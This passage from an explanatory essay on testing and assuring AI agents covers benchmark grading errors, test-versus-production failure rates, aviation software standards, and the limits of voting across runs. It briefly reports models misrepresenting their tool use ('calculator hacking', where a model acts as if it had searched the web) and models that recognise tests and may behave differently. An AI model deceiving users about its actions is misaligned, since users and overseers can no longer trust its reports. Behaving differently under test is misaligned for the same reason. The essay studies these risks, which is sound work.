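| Model | Airline success rate, original tasks | Airline success rate, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the corrections, which included fuller instructions for the simulated customers, so part of the gain may come from clearer requests. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.4 percent of airline runs. Excluding tasks with wrong reference answers raised its success rate to 55.3 percent, and also excluding tasks with faulty customer instructions raised it to 60.0 percent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that errors and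 ambiguities in the airline tasks had understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50 percent.

These errors all make agents look worse than they are, but others make them look better. In the corrected certificate task, the agent should leave the database unchanged, which an agent that crashed at the start would also do. *Veritas* (2026), a study of graders for agent tasks, found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, on which the grader could not distinguish a correct run from doing nothing.

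Graders can also miss damage outside the task. In one example from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks an agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and the agent does so but also sends new invitations to partners outside the company. A grader that checks only the meeting time would pass the run. A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't show how large a mistake was. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

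Some graders are unstable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes the marking criteria and judges the results, can give different verdicts from one grading to the next. When that happens, an agent that does the same thing every time will seem to fail on some runs and not others. The paper also describes an error in τ²-bench that recurs in every grading. A customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

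Two simple checks catch many of these problems before any agent is tested. The reference solution must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. *Veritas* reports that the reference solutions for 22 of 66 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench failed their own tests on the researchers' machines. Grading the same run twice can reveal an inconsistent judge. Finding the remaining problems requires someone to read a sample of complete runs, including runs that passed.

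### How test rates compare with production rates

OpenAI is one of the few organisations to have published the same failure rate measured before and after release, though for conversations rather than complete agent tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

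Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in production. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption of no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories.

The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of the large errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations, so that the mix of requests exactly matched production. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test system and the production system. Without those differences,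 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents that act through tools are harder to test realistically, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The alternative is to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues did this with another model, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to choose between a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Most testers have less access to such data and services. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents unrelated to the τ-bench audit of the same name, runs agents in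 isolated containers that do not fully reproduce company permissions or long-running services.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When the OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each standard evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The cues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. In the shop's case, a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345 could be such a cue.

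Misbehaviour rates in production also typically varied more over time within a single release than they did between releases, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during that period. A measured rate is therefore better treated as an estimate for recent conditions than as a constant.

An operator can allow for these differences by testing to a stricter limit. If the failure rate could be five times higher in production than in the test, an operator who wants it below 1 percent in production should show a rate below 0.2 percent in the test, which takes 1,497 runs without a failure instead of 299. The factor of five comes from a chat product, though, and a margin of that size would not have covered calculator hacking.

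### When monitoring can fill the gap

Monitoring after release can address much of this, because the requests, tools and customers are real. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop collects about 30,000 runs in a month, as many as a zero-failure test needs to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The shop can start by giving the agent 5 percent of requests and increase the share as the record grows. For mistakes that the shop can find and reverse, a modest test followed by careful monitoring may provide better evidence than a much larger test on imitated tools.

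The shop still has to check a random sample of refunds to notice failures, because customers who receive too little will complain but most of those who receive too much will not. If it checks a share *s* of all refunds, on average 1 ÷ *s* wrong refunds will occur by the time it catches the first one, whatever the failure rate. Checking 2 percent means about 50 wrong refunds, or a loss of $2,000 if each costs $40, which the shop can probably accept. If checking takes a day, the losses also include any mistakes the agent makes in the meantime, and a repeating failure on the first day of a sale could affect hundreds of customers.

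Monitoring comes too late when even one failure is unacceptable. Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how easily someone can undo them. For example, a bank can correct an internal case note, but not a completed wire transfer or a report filed with a regulator. For irreversible actions, either the evidence has to exist before release or the operator has to prevent the agent from taking them alone.

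Monitoring can also detect the first case of a very rare disaster only after the harm has happened. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would average one such failure a day.

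## What a rigorous process can show, for ordinary software and for an agent

When even one failure is unacceptable, monitoring comes too late, and no practical amount of testing can show that the failure rate is low enough. The operator has to rely partly on evidence about how the developers built the system. Aviation has relied on such evidence since DO-178 first appeared in 1982, so its accident record is a good place to see what a rigorous process achieves.

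### Accidents in which the software met its requirements

Daniels and Tudor cite a record of no airliners lost through failures to implement requirements correctly. That record excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were unsafe, and they describe four of them.

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The software requirements allowed the wing spoilers and reverse thrust to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, a sensible precaution against deploying them in the air. This condition delayed their deployment after touchdown. In July 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One thrust reverser was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever back to reverse. The requirements relied on both levers being at idle or reverse, so the software did not activate equipment that would have slowed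 the aircraft.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow failed. A flight control function called MCAS responded by trimming the nose fully down, as its requirements specified. A tester who compared MCAS with its requirements would have passed it.

Rushby found the same pattern in incident reports and anecdotal evidence, with essentially all flight software failures coming from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He suspects a weak point between the system requirements, which come from the aircraft's safety analysis, and the more detailed software requirements that developers write under DO-178B. Developers must already provide evidence that the detailed requirements comply with the system requirements, but that evidence has not always been enough.

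The record of no lost airliners also does not cover the years since 2021. Daniels and Tudor take it from a paper Daniels gave in 2011 and repeat it for the fleet in service in 2021.

### Why a good record says little about one program

A process's good record does not give the failure rate of the next program developed under it. Littlewood objects that there is little data linking development practices to the reliability that programs achieve, and that even good data would give only an average. Suppose that 99 of 100 programs developed to the same level have no faults and the other fails once in 1,000 hours. The average is one failure per 100,000 hours, but none of the programs fails at that rate. An assessor who knows only that a new program followed the process cannot tell whether it is faulty.

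Rushby also finds it puzzling that the standards limit the probability of failure conditions, yet the extra work at higher levels only adds evidence that the software is correct. Littlewood and others proposed that the two are connected because development work raises the chance that a program is *perfect*, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness because it compares the program with what the requirements should have been. The 737 MAX software, for example, met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed.

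If level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, and a faulty program is sure to fail, the process must leave faults in only about one program in a billion. Rushby doubts that it does. Software played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. He puts the true failure rate at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft heavily, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing is enough to show that even a faulty program would fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the process can leave faults in one program in 10,000 and still meet that rate, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The calculation is deliberately rough, but it suggests that the process achieves much less than the accident record seems to show.

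Some of the credit may belong to the industry instead of the standard. Rushby lists several possible explanations:

- Investigators examine every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later standards.
- Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar, and the designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart.
- Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety.
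- Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers, so problems are less likely to go unnoticed between one system and the next.
- Engineers whom the FAA approves, but whom the manufacturers employ, review the software at set stages of development.

He worries that outsourcing to companies without this background will show how much that background mattered. Agents are an even harder case. Thousands of companies build them, many with no experience of safety work, and the underlying models change every few months. A developer who adopted every DO-178C objective for an agent would have the paperwork but lack most of the conditions on this list.

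### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

DO-178C lists objectives but does not explain why meeting them makes software safe enough. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the missing explanation as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a conclusion to the evidence for it.

The argument for level D depends on two technical conclusions, that the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. It also gives reasons to trust those conclusions, including adequate planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Level C adds low-level requirements and the software's architecture, and levels B and A add arguments about independence.

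Holloway and Graydon observe that the whole argument depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements, neither of which DO-178C controls. The four accidents fit this, since every step from the requirements down to the code can be sound while the aircraft is unsafe. Holloway and Graydon also found it hard to identify the *warrants*, the reasons a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion.

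Missing warrants are a particular problem for anyone adapting the standard. Rushby notes that a manufacturer may replace an objective with another method that serves the same intent, but DO-178B rarely states the intent. Several objectives need replacing for an agent, so its developer has to work out what each one was for.

### What each group of objectives becomes for an agent

An agent combines a trained model, written instructions and ordinary code, such as the tools it calls. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 (2024), on AI in safety systems, divides such systems in a similar way. Existing standards can cover the libraries that run a neural network, which are ordinary software, but usually not the trained network. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of the full report, goes through the software techniques in IEC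 61508 one by one and comments on how each applies to AI.

Most of the comments say that the technique applies to AI as well, but this is limited encouragement because the annex covers only the parts of an AI system that existing standards can already handle. The table below repeats the exercise for an agent such as the online shop's, using the main groups of DO-178C objectives.

| Group of objectives | What it covers for an agent | Does it carry over? |
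|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Rules for what the agent must do and must never do | Yes |
| Traceability | Links from each rule to tool code, instructions and tests | Partly: the links stop at the model |
| Review | Rules, instructions, tool code, and training data if available | Partly: nobody can read the weights line by line |
| Tests against requirements | Requests written to exercise each rule, run several times | Yes |
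| Structural coverage | Tool code and the software around the model | No counterpart for the weights |
| Configuration control | Model version, instructions, tool permissions, data | Yes, with new items to control |
| Independence | People outside the team who write tests and review results | Yes |

**Requirements.** The shop can write rules for its refund agent as it would for a conventional program, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". Other rules are hard to word precisely. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians. Its developers would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. The shop would have the same problem with "make reasonable exceptions for delayed parcels".

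In machine learning, according to the report, the choice of training data replaces the formal specification, so there are no individual statements to check. A shop that writes instructions for an existing model can therefore check its rules more easily than one that trains a model on 50,000 past refund decisions, where the gift card rule exists only as a pattern, mixed with any mistakes the staff made.

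The accidents suggest that extra work on conventional software would do the most good if it went into the requirements, and work on requirements also carries over to agents most completely. An agent may handle a gap in the rules better than a conventional program would. If a customer's card has been closed, the agent might ask for another account instead of sending the money to the old one. But nobody can review that decision before the agent makes it, and the agent may decide differently on another run.

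In conventional software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. For a shop's agent, the refund limit can be traced to a comparison in the payment tool, but the rule on return deadlines leads to a sentence in the instructions, which the model may misread on some runs. A rule against insulting customers may lead only to the provider's training of the model, which the shop cannot inspect.

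A link to code shows that software enforces the rule, while a link to an instruction shows only that someone tried to address it. Listing the links is still worthwhile because it lets the shop see which rules depend on the model alone. Those are the rules to test most heavily, or to move into code if breaking them would do serious harm.

Developers of conventional safety software normally match each identified risk to its own safeguard and check the safeguards separately. TR 5469 warns that they cannot do this with a trained model, because data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles another. A sentence added to an agent's instructions can have the same effect, which is another reason to rerun the full test after any edit.

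Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University that gives some idea of what review can find. The organisers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Three people checked them independently, one by reading, one with a commercial checking tool, and one with a tool based on *formal methods*, which use mathematics to prove properties of a design. All three found all 48 errors. The formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted and cut the time by 60 to 80 percent, in one case from 52 hours to 10. Tudor's company makes that tool, so the time savings deserve some caution, but the manual reviewer found all 48 errors without it.

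The errors were in documents that a person could read. The shop's reviewers can read the agent's rules, instructions and tool code with similar care, and can use formal methods on the tools. TR 5469 calls formal verification of a complete AI system "hardly possible". It also warns against relying on partial explanations of a neural network, since understanding some layers does not rule out unsafe behaviour in others.

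**Tests against requirements.** Random sampling from the operational profile finds common failures efficiently and rare ones slowly. Suppose a rule on gift cards matters in one request in 1,000. A tester who has the written rule can write 59 different gift card requests. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 5 percent of such requests. At that rate, errors on this rule would cause fewer than one wrong refund in 20,000 requests. Random sampling would need about 59,000 requests to include 59 that involve gift cards.

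The saving depends on the test requests resembling the ones customers send and on the figure of one in 1,000 being about right. It also applies only to rules that somebody wrote down. TR 5469 similarly recommends including rare but harmful events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. Testers who do this must weight the results by actual frequency before they quote an overall failure rate.

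With an agent, each of these requests also needs several runs, because a single run can easily miss a varying failure.

The **structural coverage** objectives measure how much of a program's structure the tests exercise. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a program that pays a refund if an item is returned on time and unopened, three tests are enough: one where the item is on time and unopened, one where it is late but unopened, and one where it is on time but opened.

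Rushby says MC/DC can serve three purposes. It makes testing thorough. It also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. And it exposes code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unintended.

MC/DC works for the agent's tools but is of little use for its model. TR 5469 notes that deep neural networks typically have no branching statements. Almost any request runs nearly all of the model's code, so a single test could achieve full coverage without revealing anything about how the model behaves. The shop can still pursue each of Rushby's purposes in another way.

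To make its testing more thorough, the shop can cover combinations of inputs. TR 5469 suggests testing every pair of relevant attributes for medium risks, and larger combinations for higher risks. If a refund request has five attributes, such as payment method and country, with four possible values each, there are 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen requests include every pair of values. To make its checks more detailed, the shop can confirm that every sentence in the instructions has a rule behind it and a test that would fail if the sentence were removed. To find unintended functions, it can look for tools and permissions that no requirement calls for. If the refund agent never needs to change a customer's address, the shop should remove that ability. None of these checks reveals an unwanted tendency in the model's weights.

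**Configuration control.** As with conventional software, the purpose is to know exactly what is in service and to change it only deliberately, but there are more items to control. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), includes data, algorithm development, third-party libraries and AI tools alongside hardware and software. For the shop, the list would also include the model version, the temperature setting, the instructions, the tool descriptions and permissions, and any documents the agent consults, such as the returns policy. The test requests and the grader belong on the list too, because a change to either can alter the measured failure rate.

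TR 5469 recommends planning for changes during development, with a protocol that lists the events that could trigger a change to the model and what developers must do in response. A company that rents its model controls only which version it requests. If the provider withdraws that version, the company can no longer rerun its tests or reproduce an old failure, however good its records are.

**Independence.** People outside the development team can write an agent's tests and review its results much as they would for other software. TR 5469 recommends keeping training and test data apart, if necessary by giving them to separate teams or organisations. A new risk is that developers may use the same language model to draft the instructions, test requests and expected answers. The same misreading of the deadline rule could then appear in all three, and every test would pass.

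Ordinary software and agents differ most in the step from requirements to a working system, the step that DO-178B's clean record concerns. For an agent, much of that step takes place in the model, where reviewers cannot follow it. An agent's developers therefore cannot cite aviation's record as evidence that their own process works, even if they meet every objective that carries over. Their process can show that they considered the hazards, wrote down the rules, put the critical ones in code and tested the rest. They still have to measure how often the model follows the rules that are not in code.

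### What standards bodies do about learned components

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology only partly fits those standards, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, no such methods were known when the report came out. The report puts both of its worked examples, a car's camera system and a warehouse robot, in class II. It has no example of a language-model agent. An agent with a narrow job and well-defined outputs might qualify for class II, but a general-purpose model that reads free text and chooses its own actions looks closer to class III.

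The report hardly treats randomness as the obstacle. It describes many AI systems as deterministic once trained, with outputs that seem probabilistic only because their environment is so complex. The difficulties it lists are the missing specification, the inability to check safeguards separately, the weakness of structural tests, and *drift*, a gradual change in conditions after training. All of these would remain if a model gave the same answer every time, which counts against the inversion claim's premise that randomness is what sets agents apart.

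TR 5469 also does not propose replacing process with measured failure rates. It describes two ways to verify a learned model. One is to extract rules from the model that people can understand, which it considers harder. The other, which most of its advice follows, is to judge the model indirectly by analysing how the developers built it and what data they used. It recommends statistical evaluation as well, with a confidence interval on the error rate, but stresses that the result holds only if the test data resemble the data in service. Developers need both process and statistical evidence because they cannot verify a model by inspecting its weights.

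TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of part 1 from the German standards body DIN, the document will cover AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. Developers are to use it alongside existing safety standards. On ISO/IEC's schedule, part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

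IEC 61508 is also close to its first new edition since 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on part 1, which sets the general requirements, and part 3, which covers software (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The changes to part 3 include new requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work, and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. According to the IEC (2026) summary, the changes to part 1 include a clarification of how the standard applies to AI and new requirements on how independent safety assessors must be.

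Under the scope in the earlier public draft, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the standard would apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft gives no route for class III software, although a SIL could still apply to the hardware that runs it. The wording may have changed before the final vote.

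Engineers working on the new edition do not expect it to be enough by itself. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that none of the people he knew working on edition 3 saw any way for a deep neural network, the kind of model behind every language-model agent, to meet part 3. This is one engineer's account of his colleagues' views, but those colleagues are helping to write the standard. Many of them were also working on TS 22440, which Ladkin describes as rules for using "encapsulated" networks in critical systems. He expects it to be much more detailed than TR 5469, which he has criticised in print.

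Aviation is taking a similar course. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aeronautical systems. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds *learning assurance* to ordinary development assurance, meaning planned work on the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

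For an agent that fits none of the classes, TR 5469 leaves one option, which is to separate the agent from the safety function. TR 5469 grades AI by how it is used as well as by its technology, from level A, where AI is part of a safety function, to level D, where developers have separated it so well that it cannot affect the safety function. One way to do this is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that software cannot act outside. At level D, developers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards whatever the class of AI.

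The shop could therefore build a payment tool that refuses any refund above the price paid, and develop it as rigorously as the potential harm from an excessive refund warrants. The agent's behavior could then vary from run to run without exceeding the limit. This protects only against failures that ordinary software can detect. The tool would block a $10,000 refund on a $40 order, but would allow a $40 refund to a customer who was not entitled to one.

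## What retries, voting and independent checks can achieve

Besides setting a limit in the payment tool, outside the agent, the shop could run the agent several times on each request and compare the results. This would be pointless with ordinary software, because identical copies fail together, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. But an agent that wrongly refuses a refund may approve it on the next run, so a second run can catch the mistake. Randomness therefore makes repetition useful, but only against failures that vary between runs.

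### A vote of three runs

Suppose the shop runs each request three times and takes the decision, approve or refuse, that at least two runs reach. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote fails when exactly two runs fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three fail:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each run fails independently 5 percent of the time, a majority vote of three runs fails about 0.7 percent of the time. Voting therefore takes three times as many runs and leaves about a seventh of the mistakes.

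Now take an agent that also fails 5 percent of the time but gets 3 percent of requests wrong on every run. To reach 5 percent overall, it must fail on about 2.06 percent of its runs on the other requests. The vote removes nearly all of these random failures and none of the others:

0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.0206² − 2 × 0.0206³) = 0.031

The vote fails 3.1 percent of the time. Using five runs instead of three would reduce the purely random agent's failure rate to 0.12 percent, but this agent's only to 3.01 percent.

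The table adds this agent, as agent D, to the three the shop considered earlier. It also shows another way to use three runs, in which the shop acts only if all three agree and otherwise passes the request to a member of staff, who is assumed to decide correctly. The percentages are shares of all requests.

| Agent | When it fails | Wrong with one run | Wrong with a majority of three | Wrong if all three must agree | Sent to staff if all three must agree |
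|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% of runs, whatever the request | 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 14% |
| B | Every run on 5% of requests | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| C | 40% of runs on one request in eight | 5% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| D | Every run on 3% of requests, and about 2% of other runs | 5% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 6% |

Agent C gains little from voting because a three-run vote still fails 35 percent of the time on a request with a 40 percent chance of failure per run. If that chance were 60 percent, the vote would fail 65 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run.

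*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on when it helps to use several agents, shows that as the number of runs grows, the failure rate of a vote approaches a floor that more runs cannot lower. In practice, the floor is the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong more than half the time. For agent C the floor is zero, although even 101 runs per request would leave 0.25 percent of decisions wrong. The intraclass correlation does not determine the floor. An agent that fails every run on 1.9 percent of requests and 3.2 percent of runs on the rest has the same failure rate and correlation as agent C, but voting could not bring its failure rate below 1.9 percent.

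The paper also compares voting with spending the same money on one run that thinks for longer. In its hypothetical example, a run of normal length fails about 16 percent of the time, and longer thinking can cut that to 8 percent at best. Voting is better if the correlation between runs is 0.2, because it can cut the failure rate to about 3 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, voting cannot get below 8 percent either, and longer thinking is better.

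### What voting gains in practice

Designers of voting systems often assume that runs fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design that relies on consensus between runs, justifies this assumption by giving each run a different random seed and temperature. It also assumes that failed runs do not settle on the same wrong answer. Different seeds make the random draws independent, but every run still receives the same request, and a confusing request can cause several runs to fail together.

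Measurements on agents mostly count against these assumptions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents answered questions that required combining facts from several documents. A majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 points, whereas earlier work had found gains of 5 to 17 points for models that answer in one step. The paper attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to a wrong course and tend to recur across runs.

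*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied voting between plans for multi-step tasks. When a wrong plan from Qwen3.5-9B beat a correct one, a fresh round of sampling chose the same wrong plan on 24 of 25 tasks. These plans were often well formed, with a subtle mistake in the choice of tool or in how one step depended on another. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in word problems where only the numbers changed. Models' failures clustered on particular numbers, and the clustering grew sharper with more samples.

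Agreement between runs was much more useful as a filter. When the agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models. But they answered only 54 to 62 percent of the questions, leaving the rest for someone else. The filter also let through the 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks on which an agent was consistently wrong. For the shop, this looks more like agent D than agent A. It makes sense to involve a person when the runs disagree, but agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right.

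### What a vote needs from a task

The best result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system sampled several answers, discarded badly formatted ones and took a vote. The task suits voting unusually well because each move has a short answer that a program can compare exactly, and no move took effect until the vote was finished. Even so, a few moves needed noticeably more samples than the rest, which suggests that some errors were not independent.

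Many agent tasks lack both features. The shop can count votes on whether to approve a refund, but three correct letters to a customer will be worded differently. A person or another model must then judge whether the letters mean the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong too. Code is somewhat easier to check, because programmers can run three versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

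Actions are a bigger obstacle to voting. If each of the three runs issues its own refund, the customer is paid three times. The shop has to limit each run to proposing a refund, then pay once after the vote. This works for a single payment at the end of a task, but less well when the agent must act to learn what to do next, for example by changing a booking and seeing which seats remain. Each run then needs its own copy of the database.

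A conversation is even harder to repeat, because a customer will not go through it three times. The shop could hold one conversation and have the agent make the decision three times from the transcript. But if the agent forgot to ask whether the customer had opened the parcel, all three decisions would lack that information.

A retry doesn't require comparing answers, but the system must detect that the earlier run failed. Retries therefore suit tool errors and time-outs, which are easy to detect. The payment tool must still refuse a second refund on the same order, since a run can time out after the first refund has been issued.

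Retrying until an automatic grader accepts the answer is riskier, because each retry is another chance to produce a mistake that the grader misses. Suppose the grader misses one wrong answer in ten, at random, and the agent always gets a certain request wrong. A single attempt has a 10 percent chance of being accepted. With up to five attempts, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

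### Different programs that make the same mistakes

Since identical copies of software fail together, engineers in the 1970s proposed running several different programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority result. Some systems use only two programs and treat disagreement as a sign of an error. On the Airbus A310, a persistent difference between two programs disconnected the computer control of the slats and flaps. On railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red.

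*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a reference program supplying the correct outputs.

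Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 tests would have had two or more failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

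About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The mistakes did not come from one university's teaching either, since the common faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities. They stressed that they had tested only one application, and that N-version programming might still be useful but less reliable than the theory predicted.

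One reason for such results is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a subtler reason, which Eckhardt and Lee worked out in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. This happens even if the teams work in complete isolation.

Let *θ(x)* be the chance that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*, and let *p* be the average of *θ(x)* over all inputs. Then

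chance that two programs both fail = average of *θ(x)*² = *p*² + variance of *θ(x)*

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each of them, and no program fails on anything else. An average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as often. Multiplying the two failure rates would be correct only if every input were equally hard.

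The same equation describes two runs of an agent, with the agent's own chance of failure on a task in place of *θ(x)*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, using 23 models in total, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-test screen like the original one. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failing programs had the same fault. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Switching the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent shared failures.

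Voting still helped on average, with a mean of 131 failures for a majority of three and 387 for a single program. But much of the difference comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program mean would have been about 173. The worst trio failed 419 times, apparently because two of its programs made the same circle mistake. More than half of the single programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them.

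These votes are between fixed programs that agents wrote, not between runs of an agent at work. The online shop could use this method to calculate refunds.

### When shared failures are too rare to see

If three programs each fail once in a million executions and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one execution per second this gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which sounds good enough for an aircraft. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, so almost all of the calculated reliability comes from assuming independence.

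Testing cannot easily show that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs decide by majority vote, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failures. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate was about 10⁻⁵. Experiments can detect shared failures that happen often, but demonstrating independence at very low failure rates would take centuries of testing.

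The shop could make the same mistake with an agent that fails on one run in 1,000. If failures were independent, a three-run vote would fail about three times in a million requests. But suppose that one request in 20,000 makes the agent fail on every run. A test on 10,000 requests has a 61 percent chance of including none of these, in which case the vote will probably make no errors. The shop can address this by testing the voting system as a whole. If all 10,000 votes are correct, it can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300 at 95 percent confidence, which is far weaker than a claim of three in a million.

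### Different language models that make the same mistakes

Running models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

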